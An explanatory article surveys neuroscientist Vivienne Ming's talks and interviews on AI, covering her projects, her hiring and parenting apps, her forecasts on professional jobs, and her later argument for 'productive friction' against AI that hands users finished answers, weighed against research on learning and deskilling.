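# Vivienne Ming's public talks and interviews on AI and humanity

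## Who is Vivienne Ming, and where has Ming spoken about AI?

Vivienne Ming (born 1971) is an American entrepreneur and theoretical neuroscientist (someone who studies the brain with mathematical and computer models). Since the mid-2010s, she has spoken at conferences, on podcasts and in the press about how artificial intelligence affects people's jobs, schooling and habits of thought. Her book on the subject, *Robot-Proof*, came out in March 2026.

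Ming argues that AI should make its users more capable, and that most current products make them less capable by giving them finished answers. She has recently spoken a lot about "hybrid intelligence", her term for what people and AI achieve by reasoning together, and she ran a forecasting experiment to measure it. She says she has been building AI for 30 years, and she discusses a few of her systems in many of her talks.

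### Career

Ming earned a bachelor's degree in cognitive science from the University of California San Diego in 2000 and a doctorate in psychology from Carnegie Mellon University in 2006. Her thesis, *Efficient Auditory Coding*, shares its title with a paper on hearing that she co-wrote in *Nature* the same year. After a fellowship at Stanford and Berkeley, she became a visiting scholar at Berkeley's Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience, where she worked on neuroprosthetics, devices that restore or extend brain function. In a 2026 UC San Diego interview, *What Skills Do Humans Need to Become Robot Proof*, she recalled using AI to improve cochlear implants so that wearers could hear speech in noise.

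Ming also worked at Gild, a company whose software searched for job candidates on behalf of employers. C2SV's *Vivienne L'Ecuyer Ming*, a biography for a 2014 technology conference, gives her title there as vice president of research and insight, while later biographies call her chief scientist. According to the business school INSEAD's profile, *Vivienne Ming*, she trained models at Gild on data about 122 million professionals.

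Her own ventures are harder to tell apart. Socos began as an education-technology company and gave its name to Socos Labs, which she co-founded with Norma Ming and chairs. INSEAD describes Socos Labs as a philanthropic "mad science" incubator, and according to *Ming, Vivienne*, a participant page for a forum at CERN, the physics laboratory, she takes on some problems there for free. The Socos Labs website, however, describes it as a for-profit company, with a separate Socos Foundation for nonprofit projects. A for-profit company can do free work, but readers will probably take "philanthropic" to mean a charity.

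The Human Trust, a nonprofit that Ming also co-founded and chairs, holds data for research and is building a foundation model (a large AI model adaptable to many uses) of human development. She is co-founder and chief scientist of Possibility Sciences, which applies hybrid intelligence to scientific discovery. According to Global Travel Collection's *Dr. Vivienne Ming*, she has held the same roles at Dionysus Health, which uses machine learning against postpartum depression and the effects of chronic stress.

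Biographies differ on how many start-ups Ming has founded. The Computer History Museum's *Vivienne Ming* gives six, a library event page titled *How to Robot-Proof Your Kids (and Yourself) with Dr. Vivienne Ming* (2026) gives seven, and INSEAD gives more than a dozen. INSEAD also credits Ming with six "life-saving technologies" but does not list them.

### The speaking record

Ming spoke at more than 65 events in over 30 countries in 2019 and 2020 alone, according to *Dr. Vivienne Ming*, a page by the agency Promenade Speakers, so any list of these talks is incomplete.

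In 2016, Ming spoke to thousands of new students at UC San Diego about failure as a way to success, Clark reported in *Convocation Keynote to Students*. The following January, she sat on a panel at CES, the consumer electronics show in Las Vegas, and then talked to Dan Costa of PCMag in a conversation reprinted by Fox Business' *Fast Forward*. TEDxBerkeley (2017) also listed her as a speaker that year. In 2018, Rana Foroohar interviewed her for the Financial Times and Ian Sample interviewed her for the Guardian.

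Many of her audiences have little to do with technology. The real-estate news outlet Inman covered one talk in *How to overcome your human fallacies to reach your full potential* (2017). Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights' *Socos Labs co-founder Vivienne Ming* describes another, to nearly 300 people at an investors' conference. The Humanity at Scale podcast episode *The Ethics of Empowerment* (2025) addressed business leaders. After the book came out, BehSci Meets AI, a group of behavioural scientists, held an event on it (*BSmAI hosts Vivienne Ming*).

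| Date | Appearance | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Convocation keynote, San Diego | New university students |
| January 2017 | CES panel and PCMag interview | Technology industry and consumers |
| 2017 | TEDxBerkeley talk | General public |
| By August 2017 | Talk covered by Inman | Real-estate trade |
| 27 July 2018 | Financial Times interview | Business readers |
| 7 December 2018 | Guardian interview | General readers |
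| By December 2018 | Singularity University summit, Brazil | Technology and business |
| October 2019 | Grace Hopper Celebration, closing keynote | Women in computing |
| After 2019 | RFK Compass conference | Investors |
| 2023 | Global Travel Collection conference | Travel industry |
| 8 May 2025 | Humanity at Scale podcast | Business leaders |
| 20 January 2026 | Davos (planned, unconfirmed) | Business and political leaders |
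| By end of March 2026 | BehSci Meets AI event | Behavioural scientists |
| 12 May 2026 | Public-library talk on the book | Library users |

A recording of Ming's Singularity University talk was online by December 2018, but Ming may have given the talk earlier. Ming also spoke at the Royal Irish Academy, probably in 2017. That talk is sometimes dated to 2018, but the date appears to be based on a Silicon Republic article from July 2017.

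Ming was due to speak on 20 January 2026 in Davos, the Swiss town where the World Economic Forum holds its annual meeting, but no public confirmation has been found that she did. The Forum's page about her, *Vivienne Ming*, is an author biography, apparently from years earlier, when she still held the Berkeley post and advised the bank Credit Suisse.

Ming told PCMag in January 2017 that two books, *How to Robot-Proof Your Kids* and *The Tax on Being Different*, were on the way. Promenade Speakers later announced two books for 2021, and one speaker biography, *Dr. Vivienne Ming*, already called her the author of both. Wiley did not publish *Robot-Proof: When Machines Have All the Answers, Build Better People* until March 2026. The hardcover has 288 pages, with fifteen chapters and about thirty pages of references. Chapter 11 is titled "How to Robot-Proof Your Kids."

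### The projects Ming retells

Four projects come up repeatedly: a blood-sugar forecast for a diabetic child, face matching for refugee families, an aid for autistic children and a warning system for manic episodes. Ming discussed all four in a 2026 interview with Worth, a magazine for business leaders and investors, without citing a published result for any of them. The projects also appear in many speaker biographies, but these share whole phrases and evidently come from one text, so their agreement adds little support.

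Doctors diagnosed Ming's son with Type 1 diabetes in 2011. In this disease the body stops making insulin, and patients or their parents have to work out doses themselves. By Ming's account, the family went home with finger-prick test strips and printed sheets for writing down a couple of numbers a day. The parents recorded far more, including heart rate and carbohydrates, and Ming trained a machine learning model to predict the boy's blood sugar one to three hours ahead. That leaves time to eat something or correct a dose before the level goes out of range. She then connected the model to his medical equipment.

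UC San Diego credits Ming with inventing "the first AI for Type 1 diabetes", but her own account in Worth is more modest. She said open-source programmers had already written "loop" algorithms, which read a glucose sensor and dose insulin automatically, and that she used some of their code. By that account, she added the forecast. She may have been the first to put a learned forecast into a home-built system of this kind, but that is a much narrower claim, and establishing it would take a dated paper or code release, neither of which Ming cites. According to the 2014 conference biography, she was still developing the model, three years after the diagnosis.

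Ming now draws a different lesson from the story. In 2017, Inman quoted her as saying that her son could tell himself that "literally millions of people will be alive because he got diabetes" within a few years. One child's home-built system can't support a number like that, and she did not repeat it in either 2026 interview. Her lesson now is that hospitals and regulators were years behind the existing technology, and that every month without approval means worse outcomes for patients. She has a point, but approval is slow partly because regulators want trials, and a trial would show whether forecasts like her system's are safe to act on, since a wrong prediction can lead to a wrong dose. Ming does not tell other parents to copy her. She had professional training and a community of parents who had already done the engineering, and she calls it irresponsible to recommend the same to families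 without them.

Ming told the Grace Hopper audience in 2019 about an AI system that compared photographs of faces to find refugee children and relatives who had lost each other. She said the telecoms company Ericsson, which was working on the problem with the United Nations, had brought it to her. She built a system, grew worried when funding ran short, and pulled out. A few months later she went back and finished it. She called the withdrawal her biggest regret and drew the lesson that courage is something people practise.

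By 2026 Ming was drawing a different lesson from the same project. She said in Worth that the software matched faces across thousands of records in poor lighting, which people cannot do at scale, using techniques she had first learned on an academic project sponsored by the CIA. She now argued that a developer has to own the whole problem and keep going until something in the world has changed. The public record doesn't show whether the project met that standard. According to accounts of the 2019 talk, the system helped thousands of children, but someone still has to confirm each match between photographs and find the people. A count of confirmed reunions from Refugees United, the programme Ming names, would settle the question.

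Ming wrote software for Google Glass, Google's computerised spectacles, to help autistic children read facial expressions. She says that the tool "scaffolds" social contact and then fades out as a child stops needing it, and she uses it as an example of technology that deepens human connection rather than replacing it. *Vivienne Ming*, an earlier profile by Future of StoryTelling, describes her as creating wearable technology to help autistic children learn empathy. That is a larger claim, because a child can learn to label a frown without feeling anything about it. Researchers could test whether children stop needing the tool by checking whether those who had used the glasses for some months read faces better without them than similar children who had never had them. Ming cites no such comparison.

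Ming told PCMag in 2017 that she was involved in a project to predict manic episodes in people with bipolar disorder. An early warning could allow treatment before an episode does damage. She said that a quarter of sufferers kill themselves when they have severe attacks, but gave no source for the figure. According to her own biography, the system predicts episodes "weeks in advance". In Worth, she said that she and her collaborators had found signals of a coming episode, and that the system alerts relatives and clinicians whom the user has named beforehand, who can then step in.

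How useful that is depends on the rate of false alarms, which she doesn't give. Suppose someone has one episode a year and the model makes a prediction every week. If it gives a false alarm in 5% of the weeks without an episode, the family gets two or three false warnings a year and at most one true one. Some families would gladly accept that, but others would start ignoring the alerts.

The projects show that Ming worked on applied AI long before ChatGPT. The 2014 biography already mentions Google Glass, diabetes and bipolar disorder. The projects also illustrate reasonably well her advice to watch people struggle with a problem before modelling it, and to ask early who will be harmed if the system is wrong. But four accounts from Ming, who built the systems, aren't enough to show whether systems built this way help people more than others do.

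### Commercial interests

Worth magazine asked Ming where its readers should invest. She was sceptical of any business that depends on regulation to protect routine pattern-matching work. She said she would be "very interested" in businesses building the tools, training, measurement and governance for hybrid intelligence. In her view, the market for these barely exists yet, but every serious organisation will need them.

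Possibility Sciences, which Ming co-founded and where she is chief scientist, is a business of that kind. Its software maps how past innovations developed and lets people explore alternative paths. Ming's intended users include foundations, investors and national laboratories. Her nonprofit, The Human Trust, works on measurement, which was also on her list. It is developing a Hybrid Intelligence Index to measure how AI systems affect the people who use them. Ming described both organisations later in the same interview, so an attentive reader could make the connection, but she didn't mention it in her investment answer. The Human Trust shares its name with the last numbered chapter of *Robot-Proof*.

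Ming's research on hybrid intelligence, her book and her company all gain if the same idea catches on. That doesn't make her advice wrong. Founders usually believe in what they are building, and she was calling for "augmented intelligence" in 2017, years before her present company came up in her interviews. But because she has a stake in the idea, confirmation from researchers who don't would count for more than another study of her own. Ming applied the same standard to others in the PCMag interview, where she observed that some of her fellow CES panellists, executives of companies selling AI, had an interest in everyone believing that AI would leave us all better off.

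## What did Ming say about AI before ChatGPT?

From about 2016 to 2021, Ming talked mostly about AI that sorts and predicts, for example by judging which stranger would make a good programmer or how a child might turn out. In her January 2017 PCMag interview, which Fox Business reprinted, she borrowed a definition from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. By this definition, AI can make any judgment that feels uniquely human but takes a person no more than about five seconds, such as recognising a face or turning down a CV. She didn't count voice assistants like Alexa as AI, calling them interfaces for searching a database.

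### Gild and the case for prediction

Gild's software found candidates before they applied for a job, which recruiters call sourcing. It scored people who had never heard of the employer and gave recruiters a list of perhaps a hundred worth approaching. Each profile drew on up to 55,000 data points, according to MIT Sloan's *Facing down employment discrimination with an algorithm*, a report on a talk to business students. Quartz's *Muse, an AI-powered parenting bot, wants to help parents help their children* reported in 2018 that Ming's team looked at whether other people reused a programmer's code and how other programmers rated it.

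Ming's example for the students was Jade Dominguez, who had taught himself the programming language Ruby. By her account, recruiters spend five seconds on a CV and look at the name, the school and the last job. Dominguez had a Hispanic surname and no school or job to show, so they would have shredded his CV. Gild's model ranked him the second-best Ruby developer in Los Angeles, and Gild hired him. One hire can't show how often the model was right, and Ming gave no error rate.

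Her claim that the usual hiring measures are poor predictors of success has grown stronger over the years. In GBH's *Apps That Aim to Give Parents Superpowers* (2016), a story from the broadcaster NPR, the claim was only that grades and test scores were less predictive than signs of traits like a growth mindset, the belief that effort can improve one's abilities. In 2020 she said that a person's school or past job predicts nothing about the quality of their work "once I know other things about you", according to Top1000funds' *Back VC to solve inequalities*. By 2026 she was telling Worth, without either qualification, that test scores and grades don't predict thriving.

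The 2020 version is the most precise, but it is easy to misread. A degree may add nothing for a company that already has thousands of data points on a candidate and still be useful to one that has only a CV. The data also have a selection problem, because employers had already screened many of the people in Gild's database on grades and schools. Grades vary less among the people who passed, so they predict less, even if they were informative in the initial screening.

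Ming used the same database to estimate what she called the "tax on being different". She started with José Zamora, a job seeker who changed his name to Joe on his CV in 2014 and began to get offers. Domino Data Lab's *Bias*, an account of a 2018 talk, reports that she compared 4,896 software developers called José with 7,105 called Joe. Ming found that José typically needed a master's degree or more to have the same chance of promotion as a Joe with no degree whose work was equally good. She put the lifetime cost to José at $500,000 to $1 million. Thousands of careers are much better evidence than one man's experience, but Josés may also differ from Joes in age, location or immigration status. Sending employers identical CVs under both names would isolate the effect of the name, at least on hiring.

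Ming left Gild in 2014. She later said in *Women with Byte*, an undated Digital Trends profile, that she had discovered companies using the software in ways that would make bias worse, and that clients then asked for new tools that would have increased it further. She opposed building them, which became a problem for other executives. The profile doesn't identify the clients or describe the tools, and it gives only her side. She advised others in the field to stay out of any situation they wouldn't be willing to walk away from, because it is hard to refuse when a start-up is running out of money or someone offers a billion dollars.

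### Muse and the surveillance problem

Ming's second objection to prediction would apply even if the customer were honest. She called prediction a "cursed crystal ball". Telling parents that their daughter will win a Nobel Prize makes her less likely to win one, she told NPR, and telling them that their son may drop out of school could make him more likely to do so. She wanted to use the same methods to change children's lives instead of grading them.

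In 2016, Vivienne Ming and Norma Ming created Muse, an app for parents. Each day it asked a parent one question, such as whether the child had been to a library in the past month, and suggested one activity. Parents could add recordings or photographs of drawings. The software built a profile of the child across 50 traits and chose the activity it rated most likely to help. Parents didn't see the scores. One evening it suggested that an NPR reporter play Simon Says with her four-year-old using words like "behind" and "between", with a note that this promotes, among other things, "fluid intelligence". The reporter enjoyed the game but thought that was a lot to expect of it.

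By March 2018 Muse had about 2,700 users. Quartz reported that Ming's education company was testing it by comparing its estimates with conventional assessments of the same children. This can show whether Muse measures a trait correctly, but not whether its activities improve the trait. To test that, Ming would have had to give Muse to some families at random and compare their children with the rest a few years later. There is evidence that text-message services for parents work, but mainly for outcomes like knowledge of prenatal health, which is very different from a child's creativity.

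Wired ran Vauhini Vara's 2016 interview with Ming under the headline "We Will Literally Predict Their Life Outcomes". Researchers have since tested such predictions in the Fragile Families Challenge, which used data on families from a child's birth to age nine to predict outcomes at age 15, such as the child's grades or the family's eviction. According to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), the best models reached an R² of about 0.2 for several outcomes. This means their squared error was a fifth lower than that from guessing the average for everyone, and a typical error was only about 11% smaller. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) extends the test to hundreds of outcomes, with thousands of models for each. Most outcomes were not very predictable, and the winning models did little better than an extremely simple benchmark.

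These results don't prove that Ming's project was impossible. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) cautions that larger datasets and more informative measurements may make some outcomes more predictable, and Muse was meant to collect richer data than a survey does. *Large language models predict cognition and education* is a partial counterexample because it reports success using essays by people born in Britain in 1958. But Ming has not cited any result for Muse that would justify Wired's headline.

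Muse also needed a lot of information about children, and Ming acknowledged that parents would have to trust her team with it. "It boils down to, do you believe us?" she told Quartz. Families could get their data back, but they couldn't remove what the model had already learned from it. The reporter asked whether a government could use such data to sort children into schools or future jobs.

Her work for employers raises similar worries. Ming told Digital Trends that her team was building AI to detect stress from speech and eye movements, so that a company could see whether a new policy was harming its staff. She wanted it to monitor groups, because "bad things happen when companies know what's going on with individuals". Yet in 2020 she described tracking every employee at a company of 500,000 to find out what drove productivity. Her answer was "sacrifice", such as helping a colleague on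 another team for no reward. A group average requires data on individuals, so the protection depends on whoever holds the data. Poor accuracy would undermine the promised benefit without making the systems safer, since an employer can act on a wrong score as easily as on a right one.

### Bias and the right to an AI

Ming told Ian Sample of the Guardian in December 2018 that AI can't fix a bias its owner can't fix. She had made the same point in the talk that Domino Data Lab covered, saying that if a company hasn't been hiring the right people, a neural network trained on its records won't identify them. Amazon's experimental recruiting tool is the standard example. Quartz's *How to fix bias in AI* explained in 2020 that the company had historically hired women at lower rates and the algorithm learned to copy the pattern. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

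The claim is too strong if taken literally, and Ming's own work at Gild is the best evidence against it. By her account, the model found Dominguez, whom human recruiters would have passed over, and her analysis of Josés and Joes exposed a bias that many employers probably didn't know they had. A model that predicts whom a company would have hired will reproduce the company's prejudices, but one that predicts whose code other programmers reuse may avoid some of them. Ming's point still holds to the extent that someone has to choose the second target and act on the model's predictions.

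Sample's interview appeared under the headline "AI is a human right". Ming explained the idea most clearly after ChatGPT's release, in RFK Human Rights' *Charting The Course*, where she said that people should have access to AI "acting unambiguously on your behalf", just as they have access to a lawyer or a doctor. So an account with a chatbot wouldn't necessarily satisfy that right.

The need for a personal AI is clearest when someone else's AI is making the decision. White (2019), in *Is AI compatible with civil rights?*, reported that Ming told investors that the way business approaches AI is fundamentally incompatible with civil rights. A few companies control the infrastructure and run it in the interest of a few people. Ming gave the example of bail, where a defendant has no AI of their own to help argue for release. She said a person doesn't have a right without a mechanism for exercising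 it. In a later article, Ming applied the argument to loans. Even a lending algorithm that works as intended is meant to maximise the lender's returns, and the applicant cannot cross-examine it.

In 2019 she didn't say who would provide this AI. She doubted that regulation was a "solid solution", since companies would get around fixed rules as a river flows around a tree. She had no faith in ethics training for engineers either. She wanted to shift power towards consumers and let them decide which data to share. Manny Medina, chief executive of the data-centre company Cyxtera, disagreed on the same panel and argued that government was needed. Her later article names a provider for one case, a test for postpartum depression. Her nonprofit holds the data and owes its duty to the patient.

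A right to AI lacks the backing that the right to a lawyer has. In American criminal cases, the state pays for a lawyer if the defendant can't afford one, professional rules punish a lawyer who betrays a client, and the court has to listen. A right to AI would need someone to pay for the system, someone to check whose interests it serves, and a rule that courts and lenders must consider what it produces. A charity could pay for the system and perhaps check it, but only law can make courts and lenders consider its output. Ming is probably right that detailed rules go out of date quickly, but a right that nobody enforces depends on goodwill, which she doesn't trust.

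### Who benefits first?

In the same Guardian interview, Ming argued that new technology first helps the people who need it least. People with money and education hear about a tool sooner, can pay for it and are better prepared to use it well. Unless someone deliberately brings the tool to everyone else, the gap grows, even if nobody is worse off in absolute terms. At an investors' symposium in October 2018, she said that AI able to increase children's intelligence should be a "universal vaccine" and not something the wealthy give their own children, Top1000funds reported.

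Muse had this problem. In 2016 it cost $25 a year, and Ming was offering it to large corporations as an employee benefit. Justine Cassell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, told NPR that the target customers were "definitely upper middle-class parents". Ming shared the concern and was working with nonprofits in India, China and South Africa on free versions for poor and rural families.

The best-known evidence on the other side is *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025), which studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced, in stages, an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. Agents with access resolved about 15% more issues per hour on average, and the less skilled and less experienced improved in both speed and quality. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. A likely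 reason is that the assistant had learned from successful conversations and passed on habits that the best agents already had.

This is strong evidence against the idea that skilled people always get more out of AI. It is much weaker evidence about who gets access to AI, because the employer supplied the tool and decided who would have it. Solving more issues per hour also doesn't necessarily mean higher pay. Ming's argument looks stronger for products families have to find and buy themselves, like Muse, than for tools employers hand out.

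### From "blindsided" to the "Jiffy Lube economy"

The Financial Times ran Rana Foroohar's July 2018 interview with Ming under the headline "The professional class is about to be blindsided by AI". Ming expected automation to affect jobs "top to bottom", because so much professional work is complex but repetitive. Many people at the time expected it to hit factory and farm work hardest. At the October 2018 symposium, she predicted that low-paid jobs would survive while demanding roles such as lawyer and doctor would disappear, and that AI would write the vast majority of code. She cited research in which lawyers took 90 minutes to read a contract and AI took 22 seconds.

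Ming already had a second version of the forecast, in which the jobs survive but get worse. In the PCMag interview, she imagined a medical scanner with built-in AI. A well-trained doctor could use it to provide 200% of today's value at 120% of the cost. But she feared that clinics would instead run like Jiffy Lube, the American oil-change chain, with "a pair of legs" carrying the scanner around, for 80% of the value at 20% of the cost.

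With these percentages, which are only illustrative, the cheap clinic gives four times today's value per dollar and the doctor about 1.7 times. But if treatment today is worth at least what it costs, the doctor still leaves the patient better off after paying than the clinic does. For example, if today's value and cost are both $100, the doctor yields $80 of net benefit and the clinic $60. So the cheap clinic wins only if patients can't afford the doctor, or if whoever pays, such as an insurer, cares more about the bill than about the patient's health. That happens often enough to make the fear reasonable, but it isn't inevitable.

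Ming also predicted in 2017 that each displaced worker would retrain into a job paying 80% of the old salary, and then have to retrain again. Two rounds would leave 64% of the original salary. In the same interview she said that in ten years no programming jobs would pay $120,000 a year. The ten years end in January 2027, and plenty of such jobs still exist.

By 2026 the second version had replaced the first. "The jobs aren't vanishing," Ming told Worth. "They're deprofessionalizing." In her account, mechanics who can diagnose an unfamiliar fault still charge high prices, but school leavers with a machine now do most of the routine work. She expects the same in medicine, law, consulting, finance and much of software engineering. A professional qualification keeps competitors out, but its holders lose the extra pay it brought once AI can match patterns as well as they can.

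Most of the 2026 labour data are about jobs and hiring, though, not pay. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. In November, Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* covered a report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group. The report estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. The gap came from employers hiring fewer people, not from layoffs, and the report treats AI as only a possible cause.

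Evidence from elsewhere is weaker. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, as one would expect if a weak economy were responsible.

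So the data fit part of the 2018 warning, at least for young Americans looking for their first professional job, but they don't yet test the 2026 claim. Employers usually find it easier to stop hiring than to cut current employees' pay, so a fall in hiring could be an early sign of what Ming describes, or it could be unrelated.

Average salaries won't settle the question either. Suppose a law firm has five juniors on $60,000 and five seniors on $140,000, an average of $100,000. It doesn't replace juniors who leave, until only two are left, and it cuts the seniors' pay by 10%. The average rises to about $107,000, although nobody got a raise and most of the remaining staff earn less. A better test would be to track the same people's pay over several years, along with starting salaries, in professions that need similar qualifications but differ in their exposure to AI.

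The economist David Autor sees AI creating "work and pay gains for large numbers of less-skilled workers", in the words of a Financial Times article quoted by MIT News. The process Ming describes, in which the mechanic loses the premium, could also give the school leaver who takes over the routine work with the machine a better job than before. That depends on how much of the saving goes to the new worker rather than to the owner or the customer. In 2017, Ming guessed that most of the new jobs would be ones that people don't want.

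## How did Ming's message change after generative AI arrived?

After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Ming gradually spoke less about who owns AI and more about what daily use does to a person's thinking. She still focused mostly on ownership in the RFK Human Rights conversation, which probably dates from 2024. She worried that OpenAI, Google and a few other companies were gaining power over decisions about jobs, health care and legal cases. She said that AI could do good, but that she kept coming back to the question "for whom?"

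By May 2025, the notes for the Humanity at Scale podcast listed a "Better After Use" principle for judging technology. That November, Ming wrote on Bluesky that many people fear a malevolent AI, and asked about AI that is "too…nice". In January 2026 she said on the business podcast Digital Disruption, in the episode *Top Neuroscientist Says AI Is Making Us DUMBER?*, that she feared for people's cognitive health and students' learning. Claire (2026), in *AI Should Make Us Better*, summed up her view as a fear of AI "defining us" rather than replacing us.

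None of these statements is from 2023, so the change may have begun earlier. The hosts also explain some of it, since a human-rights organisation will ask about power and a health podcast about brains. Ming hasn't dropped the older concern, and in the January interview she repeated her point about who benefits first from new technology. Her preference for augmenting people over replacing them hasn't changed since 2017.

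### From cheap answers to productive friction

Ming's current argument starts with a distinction between well-posed problems, which have a known question and a right answer, and ill-posed problems, where even the question is unclear. (Mathematicians define "well-posed" more strictly.) In Innovators Inside's *How to Use AI to Build Better Thinkers, Teams, & Companies* (2026), she suggested as a rough test that a problem is probably well-posed if anyone with a similar education would give the same answer. By this test, reading a routine X-ray is usually well-posed, while deciding how to treat an unusual patient often isn't.

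Chatbots now answer well-posed questions almost for free, so Ming expects people to earn less by answering them and more by working on ill-posed ones. She still wants schools to teach the basics, because she thinks people learn to handle ill-posed problems by first working through well-posed ones. She often mentions her graduate students at Berkeley, who knew far more about their subjects than she did. Her job was to teach them what to do when existing theory didn't give them an answer.

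Ming uses the term "efficiency lie" for AI companies' common promise that their products will do the boring work and leave people free for the creative work. In *Becoming Robot-Proof*, an extract from her book, she argues that automating routine work simply creates more of it. She bases this on an economic model of how readily employers swap people for machines as prices change. Her everyday example is that if AI reads and writes your emails, you get more of them.

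More emails don't necessarily mean more work, though. Suppose someone handles 20 emails a day at ten minutes each, or 200 minutes. If AI cuts the time to four minutes each and the number of emails doubles, they take 160 minutes. The number would have to rise above 50 before email took more time than it used to. Ming is probably right that extra emails use up some of the time saved, but whether they use up all of it depends on the job.

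Ming next describes an "Information-Exploration Paradox". "As the cost of information approaches zero, human exploration collapses," she wrote in a Wall Street Journal essay in April 2026, quoted in Slashdot's *Is AI Cannibalizing Human Intelligence?*. She calls it a paradox because more accessible information ought to make exploring easier. She argues that people explore because not knowing is uncomfortable, and a chatbot removes that discomfort before they start. She mentions students who do better on AI-assisted tasks and worse afterwards, and developers who ship more code but understand it less.

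People have made similar complaints about earlier tools. One Slashdot commenter pointed out that Plato has Socrates argue that reading makes people forgetful. Ming told UC San Diego that the comparison with calculators fails because a calculator does the arithmetic but its user still has to do something with the result, whereas an AI agent can do the entire task. That difference applies when people hand over the entire task, but someone who asks a chatbot for one fact in the middle of an argument is using it much like a calculator.

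Ming's remedy is productive friction, difficulty that designers leave in a tool because working through it improves the user. She judges a tool by whether it makes people better while they use it and leaves them better than they started after they switch it off. Singularity University's *More Than an “Efficiency” Boost*, the description of one of her talks, calls for tools that change people "even after we've powered them down". By her account, much of social media doesn't make people better even while they're using it.

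The second half can't apply to everything. Someone with a cochlear implant hears no better once it is off, but that doesn't make it a bad product. Ming allows for this with a rule from her early work on neuroprosthetics: a device should either replace a lost ability or challenge an existing one. The harder cases involve abilities that people still have but may no longer need.

"Better than where they started" is also too easy a standard for education, because a student who practises algebra for a term will usually improve with almost any tool. It would be fairer to compare the student with a similar one who practised without the tool.

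### Google Maps and the Nemesis prompt

Each year Ming gives a lecture to engineering and entrepreneurship students at Berkeley and asks them to redesign Google Maps so that users are better navigators when they arrive than when they set out. She says most of their proposals amount to an app that gives people only what they need, when they need it.

Ming says she looks at Google's suggested route first, because it can reflect an accident across town that she couldn't know about. Then she considers what the app probably doesn't take into account, such as a football game that will make a certain left turn hopeless. She picks another route and tries to beat the app's time without speeding. This way she gets the traffic information but still has to think about where she is going.

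This habit is sensible, but it doesn't change Google Maps. It relies on users choosing to make extra effort, which Ming says most people don't do, and it requires local knowledge. In The Model Health Show's *How Artificial Intelligence is Making Humans Dumber*, she set the challenge of getting from Charles de Gaulle airport to a hotel in Paris and being better for it, then answered with her routine for Berkeley. An app for visitors might show the whole route at the start, then hide it and alert the user only after a wrong turn. That would build the friction into the product, where it belongs by her own argument.

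Ming's method for writing is the "Nemesis prompt." She drafts a chapter without AI, then tells Gemini, Google's chatbot, that it is her lifelong enemy and has found every mistake she has ever made. She asks it to explain in detail why the draft is wrong and how to improve it, and sometimes follows up by asking it to play a bored reader. She treats the criticism as an editor's note rather than as fact, and looks for the problem behind it, which may differ from the one in Gemini's response. She says the method slows her down at the time but probably saves time overall, and that Gemini's criticism hurts less than a person's.

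Kawasaki (2026) also recommends the prompt to listeners in *What Makes Humans Remarkable in the Age of AI with Vivienne Ming*, and it takes almost no effort to try. But a chatbot told to find faults will find them in a good draft too, because it is still doing what the user asked, as it is when it flatters. Ming has the experience to discard bad objections, but a 15-year-old with a history essay may not, and could replace a correct paragraph with a worse one. A simple test would be to plant ten errors in an essay, run the prompt, and count how many errors the chatbot catches and how many sound sentences it criticizes.

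### Does relying on AI cost people their skills?

Ming says the golden rule of AI tutoring is that students never learn anything if the tutor ever gives them the answer. She adds that only tutors that never give answers are better than having no AI.

The best-known experiment supports part of this. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practising mathematics. Some had a standard chatbot, some had a tutor chatbot that gave hints written with teachers' help, and some had no AI. During practice, the standard chatbot raised scores by 48% and the tutor chatbot by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the standard chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the tutor chatbot did about as well.

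Unrestricted answers did harm, and hints largely prevented it. But the students given unrestricted answers scored 17% below their classmates, which is very different from learning nothing. The tutor that gave hints didn't beat having no AI, though under Ming's rule it should have.

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) had a more encouraging result. In a randomised trial with 194 physics students at Harvard, the median student learned more than twice as much from an AI tutor as from a class built around problem-solving. The tutor did give some answers, revealing solutions one step at a time. Students took the tests straight after the lessons, so the results don't show how much they remembered months later.

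Older research also raises doubts about the rule, since it shows that people can learn from an answer if they study it. Sweller and Cooper (1985) found in *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* that beginners who studied complete solutions then solved similar problems faster than beginners who had worked the problems out themselves.

A Stanford review found that only 52 of 1,686 papers were studies that could test cause and effect, Education Week reported in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (November 2026). Students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. Ming's advice to avoid tools that do the homework is sound, but she goes too far in saying "never."

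Her second example is colonoscopy. Ming says that doctors in Portugal became "substantially worse" at it without AI once they were used to having it, and thinks the study may have appeared in the journal PNAS. She almost certainly means *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, a Polish study published in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology. The study compared colonoscopies that doctors at four centres performed without AI before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

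That is six fewer patients in every hundred, a serious drop if AI caused it. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never got AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. Even if the loss is real, patients may be better off overall if AI is always available and finds more growths, so it isn't obvious what hospitals should do. Ming accepts this tension and asks who would want to die of a diagnosable cancer so that doctors can feel good about their jobs. Regular sessions without AI would be an easy precaution.

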